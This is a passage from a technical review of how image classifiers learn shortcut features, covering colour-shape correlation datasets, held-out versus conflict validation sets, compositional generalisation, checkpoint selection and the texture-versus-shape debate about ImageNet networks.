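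The sizes of their uncorrelated datasets fit this description. Seven shapes, seven colours and seven textures make 343 combinations, and ten images of each give the 3,430 training images. The ten colours and ten textures in total make 100 pairs, of which 49 occur in training. The other 51 pairs, each combined with seven shapes at ten images per combination, give the 3,570 validation images. If shape is the target, colour is new in 30 of the 51 pairs and familiar in 21.

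Hermann and Lampinen gave the validation images in the correlated datasets the same correlation as the training images. They reasoned that training and validation images come from the same distribution in many real datasets, but acknowledged that uncorrelated validation images would also have been reasonable.

Hermann and Lampinen don't say how they paired held-out colours with shapes. If every triangle is red in validation as well as training, only its texture can be new. The image pool contains 2,100 such images (seven matched pairs, three new textures and 100 renderings of each combination), but every validation set had at least 4,900, so they must have either reused images or given some shapes new colours. This matters because a classifier that uses only colour would score perfectly if only the texture were new, but would have to guess if the colour were new.

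They also define the match probability over ten values, with chance at 0.1, although the training sets contain seven, for which chance is 0.143. They may have applied the stated probability directly to the seven colours. Alternatively, they may have sampled from all ten and discarded images with held-out colours, which would change a match probability of $p$ to

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\frac69(1-p)}=\frac{3p}{2+p}.$$

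This changes a stated probability of 0.1 to 0.143, 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.93. At 0.9, the expected number of images that contradict the colour rule would fall from 490 to 338. That isn't enough to explain why suppression stayed roughly constant over most of the range, and a probability of 1 is the same under either reading.

### Three classifiers on a small grid

Suppose that every triangle in a training set is red, every square is green and every circle is blue. Purple never appears. Three classifiers have to name the shape:

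- The shape-only classifier ignores colour.
- The colour-only classifier answers "triangle" for red, "square" for green and "circle" for blue. It has no rule for purple and always answers "triangle".
- The colour-first classifier uses colour when the colour is familiar and shape when it isn't.

The colour-first classifier gives these answers:

| True shape | Red | Green | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
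| Triangle | Triangle | Square | Circle | Triangle |
| Square | Triangle | Square | Circle | Square |
| Circle | Triangle | Square | Circle | Circle |

The next table counts the correct answers of all three.

| Test images | Shape-only | Colour-only | Colour-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training combinations | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Purple shapes | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Conflict images | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

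Validation on purple shapes exposes the colour-only classifier but can't distinguish the colour-first classifier from the shape-only one.

A network could behave this way without a special rule for unfamiliar colours if it adds up evidence from both attributes and gives colour more weight. If a familiar colour adds 3 to the score of its paired class and a shape adds 1 to its own, the network classifies a green triangle as a square. A purple triangle gets no points for its colour, so the network classifies it correctly. The Waterbirds networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained at a match probability of 1 showed a similar pattern, doing well on grey backgrounds, which were new to them, but badly on natural ones.

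The choice of held-out colours can also affect the result. If the triangles in training were red, a network might treat orange as red and call an orange square a triangle. The validation set would then reveal some of the network's reliance on colour, but only because orange resembles red. Averaging over several splits, as Hermann and Lampinen did, makes the result less dependent on any one choice of colours.

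A network can score low on held-out attribute values without using a shortcut, because new textures or backgrounds can make the target harder to recognise.

### What each kind of test detects

The probability of seeing a label $y$ together with an attribute value $a$ is the product of two terms:

$$p(y,a)=p(a)\,p(y\mid a).$$

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* distinguishes two changes that a classifier may face after training. Unseen values change $p(a)$, the frequency of each colour, while a broken correlation changes $p(y\mid a)$, the frequency of each shape among images of a given colour. A validation set that adds new colours but keeps the old correlation for familiar ones tests only the change in $p(a)$. *OoD-Bench* (2021) makes a similar distinction and finds that existing test datasets contain the two kinds of change in varying amounts, so a good score on one dataset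 may not carry over to another.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out values | A network that can't recognise the target without a familiar second attribute | A network that uses the target only when the second attribute is unfamiliar |
| Held-out combinations | A network that can't recognise familiar values in new pairings | Reliance on a strong correlation, if each value still appears in many combinations |
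| Conflict images | Which attribute the network follows when two familiar ones disagree | Reliance too weak to change the answer |

A held-out combination is sometimes also a conflict image. In the small grid, a red square is both, because red appeared only on triangles in training. *Complexity Induction* (2026) uses three shapes and four colours and, in one version, withholds only red circles and yellow triangles. Red still appears on rectangles and triangles, so it doesn't identify a single shape. Red is some evidence against a circle, since the training set has no red circles, but this evidence is much weaker than a perfect correlation would provide.

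Balanced test sets contain both matched and conflict images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a training set of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, and a test set in which all the attributes are independent. Two-thirds of the images that combine these shapes and colours are conflict images, so a colour-first classifier would score 33% across all the combinations. Scimeca and colleagues' off-diagonal test works in the same way.

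*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) separates conflict images with familiar textures from those with unfamiliar ones to identify a classifier that uses texture first. Its networks train on ten object categories, such as bears and bicycles. In 450 test images, the shape comes from one of these categories and the texture from another. In 300 more, the shape is familiar but the texture comes from one of six categories absent from training, such as elephants. A texture-first classifier would do badly on the 450 images and well on the 300, while a shape-only classifier would do well on both. Researchers disagree about how to interpret images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, but the same split would work for any two attributes.

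A network can also fail on conflict images because it can't recognise the target at all. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, checked for this by training networks both on images with a single useful attribute and on images with several. Some architectures couldn't learn to use shape even when it was the only useful attribute. Others could, but relied more on colour or texture when those were available.

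A clean check of this kind is harder with photographs. Park and colleagues describe their object-suppressed CIFAR-10 images as approximate because the dataset doesn't mark which pixels belong to the object.

### More combinations or more images

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether a network can name both attributes of an image in combinations it has never seen. They gave each attribute $n$ values and included each value in $k$ training combinations, which gives $nk$ combinations for training and leaves $n(n-k)$ for testing. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights, with a separate final layer for each attribute.

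The choice of $k$ also determines how strongly the attributes are correlated. Each colour appears with $k$ of the $n$ shapes in training, so colour provides $\log_2(n/k)$ bits of information about shape. At $k=1$, colour determines shape completely, as it does at a match probability of 1. Every test image has a shape that never appeared with its colour in training, so a network that uses colour to rule out shapes will always rule out the correct one.

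With three values and two combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. For coloured digits, accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy fell much less for at least one attribute. It fell by only 3% for orientation in a set of irregular shapes, and by 17% for object colour in Shapes3D, a collection of simple rendered scenes. This pattern is consistent with the networks recognising the easier attribute directly and partly inferring the other from it.

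Uselis and colleagues then tested whether more images would help. With three values and one combination per value, they increased the training set fourfold, but accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. More images are especially unlikely to help in this case, because the attributes match perfectly and further images can't show which attribute defines which label. But in a test on photographs of objects attached to a robot arm, more images didn't help with two combinations per value either.

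With 60,000 coloured digits in each training set, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of the ten colours to 95.1% when it appeared in eight. The correlation also weakened, with the mutual information between colour and digit falling from 1.32 bits to 0.32. The improvement could therefore come from the additional combinations, the weaker correlation, or both.

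Accuracy on unseen combinations also generally rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values, $n$, while keeping $k$ fixed. A weaker correlation can't explain this rise, because increasing $n$ at a fixed $k$ makes the correlation stronger. With two combinations per value, colour gives 0.58 bits of information about shape when there are three values and 2.32 bits when there are ten. Learning to distinguish more values may lead a network to represent each attribute separately.

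*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from varied combinations in image generators. Accuracy on unseen pairs of shapes and colours levels off once each shape has appeared in about six colours on average. With fewer colours, accuracy can vary a lot between training runs. Three runs with four shapes, eight colours and half of the combinations in training (four colours per shape on average) scored between 68.8% and 100%.

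### When attributes add up

Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value can be enough if a network represents the attributes in a particular way. Suppose its activations for an image are the sum of a vector for the shape and a vector for the colour:

$$f(\text{shape},\text{colour})=u_{\text{shape}}+v_{\text{colour}}.$$

A network that has seen green triangles, blue squares and green squares can then predict the activations for a blue triangle:

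$$f(\text{triangle, blue})=f(\text{triangle, green})+f(\text{square, blue})-f(\text{square, green}).$$

The vectors for "green" and "square" cancel out. With more values, a longer chain of familiar combinations can reach each new combination. If each value appears in only one combination, no such chain exists, because no two shapes share a colour. The proof also requires the shape and colour vectors to be sufficiently independent of one another.

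The $2n$ training combinations give $2n$ equations for the shape and colour vectors. One of these equations follows from the rest, although Uselis and colleagues describe them as independent. Adding the same vector to every shape vector and subtracting it from every colour vector leaves all the sums unchanged. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because predicting a new combination requires only the sums.

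Real networks developed this additive structure only when they trained on many combinations. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a linear decoder | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Near chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

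Sums of this kind explained more than 80% of the variation in activations only in the last phase. The decoder trained on a balanced set of all combinations, including those the network hadn't seen. In the middle phase, the activations therefore contained enough information to identify both attributes, but the network's own final layers couldn't use it reliably for new combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that this kind of additive structure is also necessary for a model to generalise from any suitable subset of combinations.

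Pretraining helped but didn't remove the need for varied combinations in the training data. Uselis and colleagues froze several large pretrained networks and trained small classifiers on their activations. On the irregular shapes, they raised the share of all combinations included in training from 25% to 93%. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 70% to 95% for a classifier with two hidden layers on top of DINOv2, and from 64% to 84% with CLIP.

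### Separate layers for each attribute

The difficulty of an unseen combination depends on how many of its attribute values the network has already seen together. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) measure this with $c$, the minimum number of attribute values that a test image shares with the most similar training image. Suppose the attributes are size, shape and colour. At $c=2$, a network might have to recognise a small blue cube after seeing small cubes, blue cubes and other small blue objects. At $c=1$, it may have seen small objects, cubes and blue objects only separately. At $c=0$, some values are new.

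Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets, keeping the amount of training data and the number of combinations fixed. Accuracy usually rose with $c$. On two of the datasets, most models were almost perfect when test images shared at least two attributes with a training image, but did poorly when the images might share only one. A network that treats "small cube" as a single unit can pass the easier test and fail the harder one.

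No model could handle $c=0$. This isn't evidence against validation with unseen colours, because Camposampiero and colleagues required the models to name the new values. In Hermann and Lampinen's validation images, the network has to name only the target, whose value always appeared in training.

The best models had a separate network for each attribute, but the extra parameters came to three to six times an ordinary network's total. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore propose *Attribute Invariant Networks*, which have a separate first layer for each attribute and share the middle layers. A mistake about colour then changes the first layer for colour but not the one for shape. For four of the datasets, the table gives the percentage of images with unseen combinations for which a model named every attribute correctly.

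| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (photographed objects) | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN (shapes from visual puzzles) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR (rendered solids) | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Separate first layers raised accuracy by an average of 23.4 points across all six datasets and added at most 16% more parameters. Much of that average comes from I-RAVEN, and the gain on the other five datasets was about 17 points.

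This design doesn't prevent shortcuts. If colour predicts shape in the training data, even a first layer trained only to predict shape can learn to detect colour, because using colour reduces errors about shape. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees that the network treats attributes independently.

Camposampiero and colleagues, who continued to train their pretrained networks, also found that these generally did worse than networks trained from random weights. Uselis and colleagues, who kept their pretrained networks frozen, found that pretraining helped. Further training on a limited set of combinations may damage a representation that was useful for other combinations, but neither study tested this directly.

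### Choosing a checkpoint

Hermann and Lampinen trained each network for 90 passes through the data and kept the checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at one point in training) with the highest validation accuracy. What this selection favours depends on how well the network recognises the target.

The table compares three validation sets for a hypothetical network that classifies shapes correctly 85% of the time, with seven training colours and a match probability of 0.9. In the set with new colours, 30 of every 51 images have a new colour, as in the uncorrelated Trifeature sets, and the rest have the same correlation between shape and colour as the training images.

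| Validation images | Shape-only | Colour-only | Colour-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the training set | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Some new colours, old correlation | 85% | 45% | 87% |
| Familiar colours, no correlation | 85% | 14% | 14% |

A developer who used the validation set with new colours would choose the colour-first classifier, although it fails on every conflict image. The colour-only classifier loses accuracy on the new colours, but classifiers that follow the correlation still score well on the familiar ones. If the network could identify shapes perfectly, the shape-only classifier would score highest, with 100% against 96%.

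Hermann and Lampinen's selection therefore probably favoured checkpoints that represented the target well. This could have made the target easier to decode and helped keep the decodability of the second attribute flat as the match probability rose. Selection can't explain the whole pattern, because it only chooses among states the network passes through. Decoding from the final checkpoints as well would show how much difference the selection made.

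When the match probability was 1, checkpoint selection could have increased or reduced colour's advantage. If shape was the target and some validation colours were new, selection favoured checkpoints that could recognise shape, so colour's advantage would have appeared despite selection. If colour was the target and some validation shapes were new, selection would have added to colour's advantage.

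Uselis and colleagues deliberately chose each checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, to see what networks could achieve under favourable conditions. Their scores are therefore higher than a developer could expect without access to the test set. Camposampiero and colleagues measured the effect of choosing checkpoints without the test set. When they chose by accuracy on familiar combinations, test accuracy was on average 9.26 points below that of the best checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy on a held-out combination gave a slightly larger gap, 9.97 points. They held out only one combination for validation, which may have been too few to represent the others.

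A developer who wants a network to ignore colour should therefore include conflict images in the validation set, or at least make colour independent of the label there. This requires knowing that colour is a likely shortcut. The final test needs separate conflict images, because a checkpoint chosen for its score on one set of images will usually do slightly worse on another.

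## Whether ImageNet classifiers prefer texture to shape

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture nearly always agree, and nobody knows exactly how well either predicts the label. Researchers have therefore tested trained ImageNet classifiers on altered pictures to find out which attribute they use, and have reached opposite conclusions with different alterations.

### A cat with elephant skin

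In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used conflict images to test whether convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as many researchers had assumed. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. All four networks in the study classified every photograph correctly.

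A style transfer algorithm then redrew the objects with small-scale patterns resembling those of a texture photograph, while keeping the overall layout the same. This produced 1,280 images, five for each pairing of an object category with a texture category. The researchers left out the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

If a network names the shape's category on $n_s$ images and the texture's category on $n_t$ images, its *shape bias* is

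$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

The formula excludes images that the network assigns to neither the shape's class nor the texture's class. Ten people also classified the images after seeing each one for a fraction of a second.

| Classifier | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The people received neutral instructions. The researchers told another ten people to ignore shape and name the texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on a different kind of conflict image, made by filling an object's silhouette with a texture.

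Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks used texture because it was enough to do well on ImageNet. One network could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about their arrangement. Its top five predictions still included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these images, the patch network scored 10.0% and the ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%. They concluded that the texture bias came from the training data rather than the network's design, though they accepted that texture may also be easier to use.

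### Changing how the network is trained

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the part of ImageNet training that causes the bias. Developers usually alter training images at random, which is called data augmentation. The standard method, random cropping, cuts out a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges it. The researchers suspected that this makes shape less reliable because it often removes part of the object. Replacing random crops with center crops raised the shape bias of all four networks they tried, and ResNet-50's rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

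They also distorted colours, blurred images and added noise. The table shows what happened to ResNet-50 as they added one change after another.

| Change added | Shape bias | Answers that follow shape | Answers that follow texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
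| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to more of the images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network named neither category on 39.9% of images in the first row and 38.4% in the last, so the changes moved answers from texture to shape without making the conflict images much easier to recognise overall. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

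Other changes to the network had less effect. A version of ResNet-50 that used attention instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. SimCLR, which learns without labels, gave 37.0%, but training with labels and the same image alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's result. Higher learning rates increased the shape bias, much as they reduced the use of shortcuts in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments.

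Networks that classified images by texture still represented shape. Hermann and colleagues froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, both trained with central crops, and fitted linear decoders to their activations on the conflict images. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the decoder identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. For ResNet-50, the accuracies were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to decode in the later layers of both networks. Some of the information about shape is therefore lost before the final layer, so the preference for texture can't come entirely from how that layer weights its input.

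### Removing one attribute at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that conflict images make networks more likely to answer by texture and people more likely to answer by shape. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, and spreads them over the background as well as the object. Participants in the original study answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

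Burgert and colleagues weakened one attribute at a time, instead of making attributes compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They suppressed shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the object's overall form, which they call global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts, or local shape. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time with written category names to click on.

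The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Classifier | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
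| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The people and all the models lost the most accuracy when the squares were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, had the results closest to the people's.

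The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the networks. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas people only had to choose that category. When the researchers instead counted each network's most probable category as its answer, the basic ResNet-50's accuracy with local shape suppressed rose from 27.6% to 36.1%, but the order of the accuracy losses stayed the same.

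Part of the disagreement with the 2018 study is about the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted any region with uniform statistics as texture, so a crowd of bottles was a texture even though each bottle has a shape. A network that recognises bottle necks would seem to rely on texture in their test but on local shape in Burgert and colleagues' test.

The pattern also depended on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical images and on satellite and aerial images. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on a set of chest X-rays, which are grey. The satellite networks lost much more accuracy than the others when texture was suppressed, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above. Even within ImageNet, 12% of the 1,000 categories were exceptions to the general rule that suppressing local shape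 reduces accuracy more than suppressing texture. Accuracy on zebras, corn and spiders' webs, among others, depended unusually little on local shape.

### How recognisable the conflict images are

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also aimed to compare shape with texture, but they criticised both the conflict images and the score. In many of the images, one attribute is barely visible. They asked people to name the shape or the texture and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

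The shape bias formula also doesn't measure how often a network's prediction matches either the shape or the texture. A network whose predictions match the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one whose predictions match the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%.

Another problem is that the usual test considers only 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000. With 16 categories, the answers of the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested matched the shape on 20% of images and the texture on 30%. With all 1,000, they matched the shape on 4% and the texture on 21%. Applying the shape bias formula to these averages gives 40% with 16 categories and 16% with 1,000. Using all the labels therefore makes the preference for texture on these images look stronger, but the shape bias is then calculated from only a quarter of them.

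The replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Each image presents only a shape or only a texture. For each image, the test ranks all the network's possible answers and gives a score of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct one, so a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores 0.5. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. Dividing either sensitivity by the sum of the two gives the network's preference for that attribute.

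On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, which suggests no clear preference, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict images. The two figures measure different things, because shape and texture never compete in the same picture in this test, and the researchers chose categories in which one or the other was easy to recognise. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use either attribute when it is clear, but it doesn't show which one the network would follow in a conflict.

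Kim and colleagues support their test partly by showing that it measures a higher shape preference in networks trained with methods meant to encourage the use of shape. This is reasonable evidence if those methods work as intended, but the same result can't also confirm that they do. Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately is probably the more useful contribution. Among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both, which a single ratio could not have shown.

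*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses the older images to test models that combine classification with image generation, and reports that the results vary significantly between objects. An average shape bias therefore depends on which categories are in the test.

### Matching the damage

A suppression test has its own weakness. If shuffling squares destroys more useful information than smoothing does, a network could lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it relies more on texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale:

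1. Describe each of 800 unaltered images by a long list of numbers that record how much detail it has at different scales and positions. No neural network is involved.
2. Find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them.
4. Describe the altered images in the same way, without refitting anything, and calculate $J$ again.

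The loss of separation is

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. A value of 0 means that the categories are as well separated as before.

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, varying the amount of each. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two alterations.

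Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, so the matching alone doesn't explain the reversal. They replaced shuffling with warping, which creates no false edges between squares, and used an ordinary blur instead of the edge-preserving filter. At one representative setting of each, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3% after warping. EfficientNet was the exception, but after matching it also lost more from blurring.

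The scale probably exaggerates how well separated the unaltered categories are, because it uses up to 512 components to separate only 800 images. It also measures the information that its fixed description captures, which may not be the information that a network uses.

### Why the tests can disagree

One network could produce all these results, because which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict is a different measure from how much its performance drops when one cue is suppressed. For example, suppose that on an ordinary photograph, shape adds $s$ to the correct category's score and texture adds $t$. On an image that combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, $s$ and $t$ go to different categories, and the network follows texture if $t>s$.

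On a suppressed image, the remaining evidence depends on how much of each attribute survives. By Burgert and colleagues' pixel measurements, the bilateral filter leaves about 80% of shape and 52% of texture, while shuffling leaves about 18% of shape and all of the texture. If the evidence shrinks in proportion, the correct category gets

$$0.80s+0.52t\ \text{ after filtering}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.18s+t\ \text{ after shuffling}.$$

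Shuffling leaves less evidence whenever $t$ is below about $1.29s$. A network with $t=1.25s$ would therefore lose more when shape is suppressed than when texture is, even though it would follow texture on every conflict image.

The same calculation works for Jiang and colleagues' measurements. Their blurring leaves about 68% of shape and 35% of texture, and their warping leaves 12% of shape and 81% of texture. Blurring therefore leaves less evidence than warping if $t$ is above about $1.19s$, so the network with $t=1.25s$ would lose more from blurring. The results of the conflict test and both suppression tests could all hold for this network, even though the two suppression papers draw opposite conclusions.

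The calculation explains the directions of the results but not their sizes. It predicts that nearly equal evidence remains after filtering and shuffling, but the basic ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy after filtering and 27.6% after shuffling. Pixel measurements may not accurately reflect how much evidence a network loses. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the false edges between shuffled squares may also cause errors.

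### Correlation or availability

A network might give texture more weight than shape because texture predicts ImageNet labels better or because it is easier to extract. Tests that alter images only after training can't distinguish these causes, even if they measure both weights perfectly.

Experiments that change the training images provide better evidence, but so far they still don't show whether networks prefer texture because it is easier to extract or because it predicts the label more reliably. Repainting ImageNet removed the correlation between texture and label, and networks trained on the repainted images learned to use shape instead. Both explanations predict this result, because a network gains nothing from texture that doesn't help predict the label, however easy it is to extract. Blurring some of the training images makes their texture both harder to extract and a less reliable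 guide to the label.

The accuracy figures from the repainting experiment roughly indicate how well shape and texture each predict ImageNet labels. ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on images with uninformative textures, so shape predicts the labels fairly well. On ordinary photographs, a network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches scored 70.0%, and one limited to 33-by-33-pixel patches scored 86.4%. Whether texture predicts the labels better than shape therefore depends on whether a 33-pixel patch counts as texture or as local shape. The scores also depend on how well each network extracts the information.

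Hermann and colleagues tested availability more directly by training new networks to name either the shape or the texture in conflict images. One set consisted of Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of a different letter. Every pair of different letters appeared equally often, so a network could hardly predict one letter from the other. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter than the small ones. Overall shape is therefore not always harder for convolutional networks to learn. But small letters are very different from fur or feathers, so the test can't show how easy natural textures are to learn.

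The controlled experiments are also a reason not to treat texture as a single attribute. When shape and texture always matched, networks represented shape better in the Trifeature dataset, but Park and colleagues' fully trained networks followed texture on CIFAR-10 photographs. We therefore can't assume that the attribute that is easier in one dataset is also easier in ImageNet just because the attributes have the same names.

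Predictivity and availability are both still plausible causes of a texture preference in ImageNet classifiers. Burgert and colleagues' results for medical and satellite images are consistent with both. The same architecture relied on different attributes in different fields, so architecture alone can't explain the difference, but the fields vary in both how predictive and how visible each attribute is.

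To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary them independently in the same photographs, as others have done for backgrounds in Waterbirds. They could repaint ImageNet so that each category's texture matched its label with a chosen probability, then retrain the network with fainter or stronger textures. Tests on conflict images would show how the preference changed, and tests on images with only texture or only shape would show whether the network could still recognise the attribute it didn't prefer.
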